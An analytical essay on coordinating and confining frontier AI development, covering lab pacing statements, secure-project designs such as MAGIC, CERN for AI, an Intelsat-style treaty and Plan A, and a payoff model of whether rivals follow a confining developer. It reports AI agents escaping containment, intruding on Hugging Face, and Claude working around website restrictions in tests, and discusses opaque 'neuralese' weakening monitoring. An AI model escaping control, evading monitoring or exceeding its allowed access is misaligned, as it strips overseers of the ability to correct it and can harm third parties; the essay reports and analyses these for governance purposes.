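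In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much more likely to have signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers also disagree with each other. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, could imagine an indefinite ban.

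The statement mentions security measures but does not otherwise discuss confinement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, criticised even that mention, as he considers human security measures futile once AI systems really start to improve themselves. If he is right, coordination is useful mainly for avoiding building such systems.

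Pachocki's essay followed on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI is nevertheless working towards recursive self-improvement because, he explains, it sees this as the only way to stay at the frontier. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since he adds that greatly speeding up research, especially in the short term, is not necessarily what the research community should do collectively.

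Amodei gave his own reasons later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident. He thinks a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage even if it had behaved no worse. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

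In 2023, Amodei rejected calls for a pause because he saw no good use for the time. Models then could not deceive people or act in the world much, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement.

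The principle is older than these statements. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for companies to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Then in 2026, leading competitors said publicly that competition was stopping them from being as careful as they would like. Since executives have little to gain by admitting that their companies are moving too fast, I think these statements are fairly good evidence of competitive pressure, but they are weaker evidence for any particular remedy.

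### The case for keeping several competitors

Competition can also reward safety, which the model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. Anthropic's founding strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", was to build carefully, succeed commercially, and make safety something that companies compete on. Business customers have good reason to prefer a model that does not delete their records or attack their suppliers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. If so, a careful company may do more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving it to others.

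This works best for faults that customers notice. A buyer can tell that a model is unreliable, but not that its developer skipped monitoring during training. Amodei still wants a race to the top, but he now thinks it also needs limits on speed.

Having several companies also means having several separate attempts at safety. Suppose each of five approaches has a 30 percent chance of working. If their chances are independent, at least one works 83 percent of the time, while a project that had settled on a single approach would have only a 30 percent chance. OpenAI, for example, has relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning to check how they behave, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. If the world's only frontier project had relied on the same method, it would have no other developer with a different method to learn from.

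More attempts make it more likely that one finds a solution, but also that one causes an accident, which was the argument against competition in the example of the five guarded models. Which matters more depends on whether people can recover from the accident. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and companies learned a lot from them, so diversity has probably been worth its risks so far. That would no longer be true once a single escape could be irreversible. A joint project could also keep competing research teams, although shared management might cut the less fashionable ones.

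Rivals and outsiders are also good at exposing faults. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to find incidents of its own. Amodei used OpenAI's incident to argue for pacing, and Pachocki's essay used a case involving another company's model to show how training can teach a model to rationalise. Competitors have a motive to publicise each other's mistakes that colleagues in a single project would not have. But they have just as strong a motive to hide their own, so faults are more likely to come to light when outsiders are affected or the law requires disclosure.

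Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

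The comparison depends heavily on how large the risk is and how much of it a year's delay would remove. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On that estimate, delay would need to remove only a small part of the risk to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the total risk at 1 in 10,000 should oppose the delay. The calculation probably overstates the harm of delay, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while companies worked more slowly on the next.

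Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. People will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems and protect them from hostile or uncontrolled agents, including those from developers outside any agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the geopolitical version of this argument: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." These are good reasons to let a joint project continue defensive research and to seek agreements that include China, but weaker reasons for American companies to race each other, because racing also makes each of them less careful.

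### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics of pacing often suspect the companies' motives. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that a general slowdown could strengthen the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. Incumbents also tend to shape the rules for their own industry. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate.

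Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this to Amodei. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf adds that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the sale. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow development (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026).

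Some evidence fits the suspicion. Nearly half of the early signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" came from Anthropic, which Karpf says is ahead. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

But Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI, which would explain its share of the signatures equally well. Many signers work for companies that are behind, and a freeze would not help those companies commercially. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to the race with OpenAI, which commercial self-interest does not explain well.

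The race models make the motives even harder to separate. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader be safer, so a rule that keeps the leader ahead can increase both the leader's profits and public safety. In Gan's model, the coordinated pace is defined as the one that is best for the companies jointly. This definition leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so the public might prefer a slower or faster pace than the companies would agree on.

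What the companies would accept matters more than whether Amodei or Altman is sincere. A company that mainly wants protection from competitors would probably favour limits on newcomers, an antitrust exemption and audits it can control. A company that mainly fears an accident would probably also accept limits on its own internal models, inspectors it cannot dismiss, and sharing profits with those who agree to wait.

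## What forms could a coordinated secure project take?

Published designs for a coordinated project differ most on whether anyone outside it may keep building frontier models, and on who may see the research. Some would move all the work into one guarded laboratory, while others would leave it with today's companies under government inspection. Several are meant more to beat or catch up with a rival country than to confine AI.

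### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest design. A treaty would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run, below outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

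The limit would have to keep falling, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²² in 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues plan to lower the threshold over time, but they admit that it may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper.

MAGIC's scientists would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4. They would attempt stronger ones only after that, in small steps. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for new ideas.

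The facility would resemble the SL5 design but have an international staff. It would be air-gapped, and its scientists would work in separate compartments. They would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, the threat of prison for leaks, and a ban on similar work after they leave. The site would be on neutral ground, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, presents the consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI.

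MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists in member countries, because some discoveries could be unsafe to publish. For example, its researchers might learn to make a small model as capable as a large one, which would help safety because small models are easier to inspect. But anyone who applied the same method to the largest existing models might get a dangerous jump in capability.

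The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which MAGIC could give to every member at almost no cost. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would share the economic gains too, although the paper gives no formula for dividing them.

The ban on outside training works better as more countries join, but secrets are harder to keep in a laboratory with staff from all of them. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let every country join the ban and admit few people to the most advanced research. Most members would leave frontier AI to a laboratory that their own scientists might never enter, in return for benefits that could be years away.

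Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would keep some of the diversity of today's industry, but security staff would have more buildings to guard.

### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. People use "CERN for AI" to mean either a public research centre that shares its work or a secured laboratory that would guard much of its work.

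In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens say they want the public research centre. They lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories. Cairne attributes CERN's success to six features. A treaty gives CERN legitimacy. It takes only public money and answers to no single company or government. Each member sends a scientist and a political delegate to its council. Its funding lasts for decades, it concentrates people and equipment in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own institutions.

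CERN relies on departing scientists to spread knowledge, which would defeat the purpose of a confined project. MAGIC would forbid its departing scientists to do similar work. Hoos and Irgens want to make Europe less dependent on American technology, and they do not argue from the danger of losing control of AI.

They also complain that the European Commission has borrowed CERN's name for a different plan, mainly a series of supercomputers across Europe. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that even Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might have only a limited part in the plan because it is outside the European Union.

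*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is the most developed plan for the secured version. Member countries would have ultimate control of the laboratory through a board of representatives, and two boards of independent experts would advise on its mission and on the scaling and deployment of its models. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. Others could join later in tiers, so that the laboratory could grow without sharing its sensitive technology with every new member. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, on no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

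Neither version would stop anyone else from building frontier models. In practice, a European laboratory would be a new competitor with better security, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually makes disaster more likely. The laboratory would reduce the danger mainly if existing developers later agreed to move their work there. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for creating an inspection agency with binding limits, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, instead of a laboratory.

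The main argument for a European or middle-power project is that it would make its members less dependent on other countries for AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Such a partnership would give its members more say over AI, but it could not slow the leaders by itself.

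### Shares and votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers a commercial precedent. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and bought the technology from competing contractors. Members invested money and received satellite service, returns on their investment and free access to the inventions.

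Votes depended on each country's expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1 percent, and the rules kept its share above half however many countries joined. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For matters such as budgets and launches, the extra 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Those three countries could then supply the votes, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good.

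The negotiations took only two years, partly because the United States dealt with just a few allies and put off the hardest questions. The United States had control during the early years, when members chose the type of satellite, and in return it promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US vote at 40 percent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a draft treaty. There are nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Ownership would be divided as follows:

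- The United States gets 52 percent.
- The other eight founders share 15 percent.
- Countries that agree to stop training frontier models share 10 percent, whether or not they join.
- Other countries and investors, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries may vote.

The United States could make most decisions alone. But releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing the aims that developers train into it would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If votes follow total ownership, the nine founders together have 67 percent, barely enough to reach the first threshold. To reach the second, the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders.

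The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut any of them down. The weights would be encrypted, with a part held in each founding country, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to take over the project.

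They are hard to combine with confinement. The split protects stored weights much better than a running model. Spreading data centres over several countries also gives spies more places to attack. It would make large training runs difficult under the SL5 draft, which requires each weight enclave to fit in one building.

Members would ban all frontier training on their territory outside the project. Non-members that also stopped frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued frontier training would lose AI-related trade.

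Forethought's proposed project would begin by speeding AI up. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, to get so far ahead that it could pause at dangerous moments. The formula by Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But China is not a founder, and Forethought recognises that leaving it out could lead to racing or conflict. If China hurried in response, the project might never get the lead it would need in order to pause. Forethought favours the plan only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

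### A project led by the US government

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies top national priority. The commission did not say who would own the models, how secret the research would be, or whether companies could continue on their own. The program would coordinate American companies, but its stated purpose was to race, with no commitment to a slower pace.

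A government could still be good at confinement. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and one government can vet staff and settle disputes faster than nine. Forethought lists bureaucracy and weaker information security among the drawbacks of an international project. The advantages it lists include greater legitimacy, a larger lead from pooled resources, and stronger checks on any one country's power.

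The United States also needs its allies more than it did in the 1960s, when it had a large technical lead in communications satellites. Today it depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make the most advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. An American project would therefore rely on countries it excluded from control. Those countries could demand a larger role, which is one reason a national project might come to resemble Intelsat.

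### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A coordinated project could also form without any new institution. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The parties would work out the terms case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

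A merger under this clause would remove a competitor when a race was most dangerous, and it would need no treaty. But OpenAI would have to judge whether the other project was close enough to AGI and careful enough. If two companies each considered themselves the more responsible, they could keep competing until one of them built AGI. A company may also learn too late that a rival is two years from AGI, since companies now keep their strongest models internal. The clause bound only OpenAI, and it did not require the combined project to confine anything.

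In 2026, Pachocki explained that OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the clause. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI has since proposed a global body to manage advanced AI, led by the United States and including China. Such a body could set common standards, but it would require much less of OpenAI than a promise to help a competitor win.

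### Plan A: common limits and public research

The main alternative to these designs is *Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of the scenario's contributors, explains the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace existing chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips go to data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses once AI systems are about as capable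 as the best human experts, and uses those systems to work on alignment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described one possible form to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. There would be no single laboratory or global regulator. Other countries would get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

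Plan A confines AI systems tightly even though it publishes the research. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the weights sit in a database that no person can view, and AI systems that do AI research run only inside guarded research data centres. A separate database holds the code, the experiments and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can request material from it or pay to run experiments on the latest models, on the same terms as company researchers. Whatever leaves the data centres also goes into a public record, through a link that carries about one megabyte per second.

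At one megabyte per second, smuggling a two-terabyte model, the size in the earlier example, out over the network would take 23 days. *Introducing Plan A* says it would take decades, which is doubtful because the weights would have to fill more than 300 terabytes for the transfer to take even ten years. The network link is therefore a weak barrier unless models become much larger or inspectors notice weights hidden in the public record.

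### Should the research be secret?

Plan A is meant to stop AI systems from escaping and thieves from taking the weights, but it deliberately lets research knowledge spread. MAGIC would prevent all three. The disagreement is therefore about the value of keeping methods secret and whether it is possible.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives rough guesses of how much of projects' algorithmic progress would get out under different levels of security. If projects published nearly everything, the figure would be about 67 percent; the rest is mostly in material that stays hidden, such as large datasets. It would be 47 percent if researchers worked behind a security boundary but went home afterwards, and auditors published redacted reports, and 14 percent even if researchers could neither leave nor send messages.

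The team that guessed these numbers says it has no security expertise, but RAND also considers know-how much harder to contain than weights. If the numbers are roughly right, an ordinary secured laboratory gives up public scrutiny to protect only about a fifth of its methods, and a project that wanted much more secrecy would have to keep its staff inside.

Publication improves safety mainly by letting many more people look for mistakes in a developer's case that a model is safe, and by removing much of the reward for dangerous shortcuts. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in streams of numbers that people cannot read. Companies have a reason to try neuralese because it might improve their models, even though it would make monitoring harder. If every method were made public immediately, a company that developed neuralese would lose a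 useful safeguard without gaining an advantage over its rivals.

In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, describes working under the present system to gather information from AI companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When more people saw the material, they raised points that the group had missed.

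Cotra would like full transparency but calls it "a very tall order". Companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system in which outside auditors work closely with the companies. The METR account is good evidence that evaluators learn too little when companies decide what to tell them, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, since a joint project could give its inspectors full access without publishing its methods.

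The strongest reason for secrecy is that nobody can take back a published method, whereas a secret project can still decide to publish later. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the announcement of the scenario, pointed out that people could use new techniques to improve models they had already downloaded.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes what could happen if the deal broke down. Plan A holds back algorithms but lets the world's stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. By that estimate, a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). The forbidden algorithms would also already be public when a country left the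 deal.

Plan A proposes putting each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the rival could destroy that government's data centres in return. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips first and improving algorithms slowly. That would need more secrecy, since software is much easier to steal than a data centre. Forethought is still sympathetic to Plan A as a whole.

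Another critic, in *AI 2040*, objects that the deal has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese discovery, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. One of Plan A's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than what exists now.

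Plan A includes China as a full partner but has no voting rules, whereas Forethought's treaty specifies voting rules to the percentage point but doesn't have China as a founder. The critic suspects that China would reject any voting rule the United States would accept. If so, a designer may have to choose between Chinese participation and a clear procedure.

How much secrecy a project needs depends largely on who else has the chips to use its discoveries. If inspectors can see nearly all the world's chips, outsiders can do less with a published method, and publishing is probably worth the risk for the public scrutiny it brings. If a few companies or countries start a project on their own, publishing would give their best methods to competitors who refused to slow down. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 percent. A project that begins without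 such a deal should expect to keep its methods secret at first, and should give outside evaluators much more access than METR had.

### What the precedents had that AI lacks

CERN is a good model for funding and governing a laboratory, but it had no commercial rivals and never had to persuade successful businesses to close their own. Its members pooled money for equipment that none of them could afford alone, and a country that left could not have profited much from finding the Higgs boson first. Several AI companies, however, can already pay for frontier models and expect to profit from them.

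Intelsat is a closer precedent for an AI project because satellite technology was valuable both commercially and politically. But the US government controlled all the rockets. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own network but could not have launched it without government help. European countries considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. No government controls AI development this way, since private companies own almost all the chips. Armed forces also built separate satellites for their secret traffic, which kept the most sensitive uses out of Intelsat. Sensitive uses may be harder to separate with AI, because a model that designs medicines might also design weapons. A thief can also copy a model, which nobody could do to a satellite in orbit.

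The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, belonged to a single state at war, so its managers did not have to share control with rival companies or win other governments' votes. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that large projects can keep secrets, because the US military hid its purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, even though some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Yet Soviet spies got inside, as Kokotajlo mentions in the interview, so the project hid its work much better from the public than from the country that would become its main competitor. The project was also a race, and it offers no example of people slowing down because the work was dangerous.

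*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, as a precedent for banning development outside the consortium. Manufacturers could switch to safer chemicals that did the same job, but MAGIC would have to forbid frontier AI before anyone had a safe substitute.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who takes part | Who controls the models | Secrecy of research | Outside development | Benefits |
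|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that joins the treaty; few researchers | The consortium | Very high; findings vetted before sharing | Illegal above a computing limit | Shared among members |
| "CERN for AI", open science | European and like-minded countries | A public research centre | Low; visiting scientists spread knowledge | Continues | Knowledge and skills for members |
| "CERN for AI", secured | European countries and trusted partners, in tiers | Member countries, through a board | High for sensitive technology | Continues | Mainly for members |
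| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy shares | Founders, with the US dominant | High | Members ban frontier training; others lose AI trade if they continue | Returns to investors; a share for countries that stop training |
| US-led project | US government and contractors | Not specified | Not specified; probably high | Not restricted in the 2024 recommendation | No plan for sharing |
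| OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause | OpenAI and a careful project that is ahead | Settled case by case | Not specified | Other companies continue | Promised to all humanity, with no mechanism |
| Plan A | The US and China first, then other countries; dozens of companies | Companies, under national regulators and foreign inspection | Low for methods, high for weights | Allowed only in inspected data centres | AI access for everyone; other countries share the wealth |

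## Would other developers follow one that confined itself?

The main objection to the proposal is that rivals would not follow a developer that confined its research. The strength of that objection depends on how much a rival gains by racing while another developer holds back.

### What the answer depends on

Suppose two developers can each either confine their research or race. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to a developer, counting both profit and safety.

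| | Rival confines | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer confines** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will confine with probability *p*, confining is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Confining is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that gives its rival only an even chance of confining should race, although both would do better if both confined.

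If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. Confining is worth 4*p*, which is higher only if *p* is above 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Racing is then the better choice even against a rival that is certain to confine.

When racing alone is worth 3, mistrust is the only obstacle, and a developer can overcome it by visibly confining its research first. Its rival then gets 4 by doing the same or 3 by racing, so it follows. Setting an example fails if racing alone is worth 5, because the rival does better by racing and the developer that confined its research gets nothing.

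The required probability also depends on the other payoffs. If confinement were less of a burden, so that confining alone was worth 1 instead of 0, and racing alone was still worth 3, the required probability would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Extra rivals raise it. With the original payoffs, if a developer had five rivals that decided independently, and got the 4 only if all of them confined, each would have to be about 92 percent likely to confine.

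Fear of an accident can also change a developer's choice. It might value sole leadership at 5 but expect a 40 percent chance of losing everything on the way there. Racing alone is then worth only 3 to it (0.6 × 5), so it becomes willing to follow a careful rival.

### Safety frameworks spread, but they were cheap

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

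Developers have plainly copied some of their safety policies from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in one footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and in another credits Meta with helping to inspire its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Meta was behind OpenAI at the time, so a company does not have to lead the field to influence it.

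Amodei thinks such copying works largely through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the press can have a similar effect, and that the leading company has the most influence. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals that adopted them.

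Outside encouragement also helped safety policies spread. The British government asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR promoted the idea to several developers. Some of the pressure now comes from law. In 2025 OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and chose to handle it through other policies. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the European Union's code of practice lists for large developers to assess.

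The spread of frameworks is good evidence that companies copy each other's paperwork and testing methods, which take some staff time, but much weaker evidence that they would copy a facility that delays every model by months.

### Who cut off the live internet first?

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their models' access to the live internet, so it looks as if OpenAI followed Anthropic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic had ended live web access for its internal evaluations by 11 October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. Campbell dates OpenAI's announcement to 23 October.

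Anthropic's measure covered testing, though, while OpenAI's covered the training of its frontier models. OpenAI also had its own reason to act, the escape of 20 September. The model that escaped was already working from a stored copy of the web, so OpenAI had begun to replace live access before Anthropic's step became public. Anthropic's step may have sped up OpenAI's decision, but it is unlikely to have caused it.

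Rules OpenAI published on 18 November still required offline training, with an automatic stop if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI's work also made it easier for others to follow. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that, while testing the new barriers, OpenAI found flaws in widely used open-source software and sent repairs to the projects that maintain it, including the Linux kernel. Any developer that uses this software can install the repairs, whether or not it wants to slow down. This raises the value of confining alone in the payoff table.

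### Anthropic's evaluators

Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of a company moving first. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside assessors access similar to its employees', and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. By the end of November, METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture had evaluators inside Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

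Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September, called for similar steps across the whole industry. The accord came only 17 days after his proposal, so the proposal may have influenced its wording, but other pressures probably shaped the accord too.

OpenAI, a rival, was already moving in the same direction for its own reasons, having come out in favour of outside assessment. On 9 September its head of global affairs announced support for a California bill that would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, although OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to change its position on some bills.

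When METR gathered information from AI companies for its risk report, it found that assessors learn much less from answers to a list of questions than from looking around. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's rivals will let outsiders look around as much as Anthropic does.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The strongest evidence against leading by example comes from Anthropic. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new policy includes a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

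Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also said that tests often could not establish whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the strictest safeguards, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone, which agrees with RAND's view that SL5 would probably require government help.

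The 0 in the payoff table represents Kaplan's argument. The argument is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to race, but stating it publicly also affects what those rivals expect. Suppose a rival had thought Anthropic 70 percent likely to confine its research, and lowered that estimate to 50 percent after the announcement. In the first version of the game, that drop would be enough to make the rival race too.

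Anthropic made the same case in June, when it asked for a way for developers to slow down together. It argued that a pause by one company would change who leads without giving society the broader deliberation it needs, according to Quartz (2026). It wanted several well-funded frontier developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was offering to develop standards with other companies "with or without government support".

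Anthropic's new policy relies more on public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February, which was to build its own system for testing its safeguards against misuse. The system had to perform at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. Such goals do not depend on what rivals do, but a company can miss one and keep training.

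A policy that changes often is also a weak signal to rivals. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Many of the edits may be minor, and a policy written in 2023 would be a poor guide to later models. But a competitor deciding whether to match a promise needs to know that the developer will still keep it when doing so becomes difficult.

Anthropic has since partly reversed its position. In October it said that rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the speed of research, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

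### Safeguards that depend on rivals

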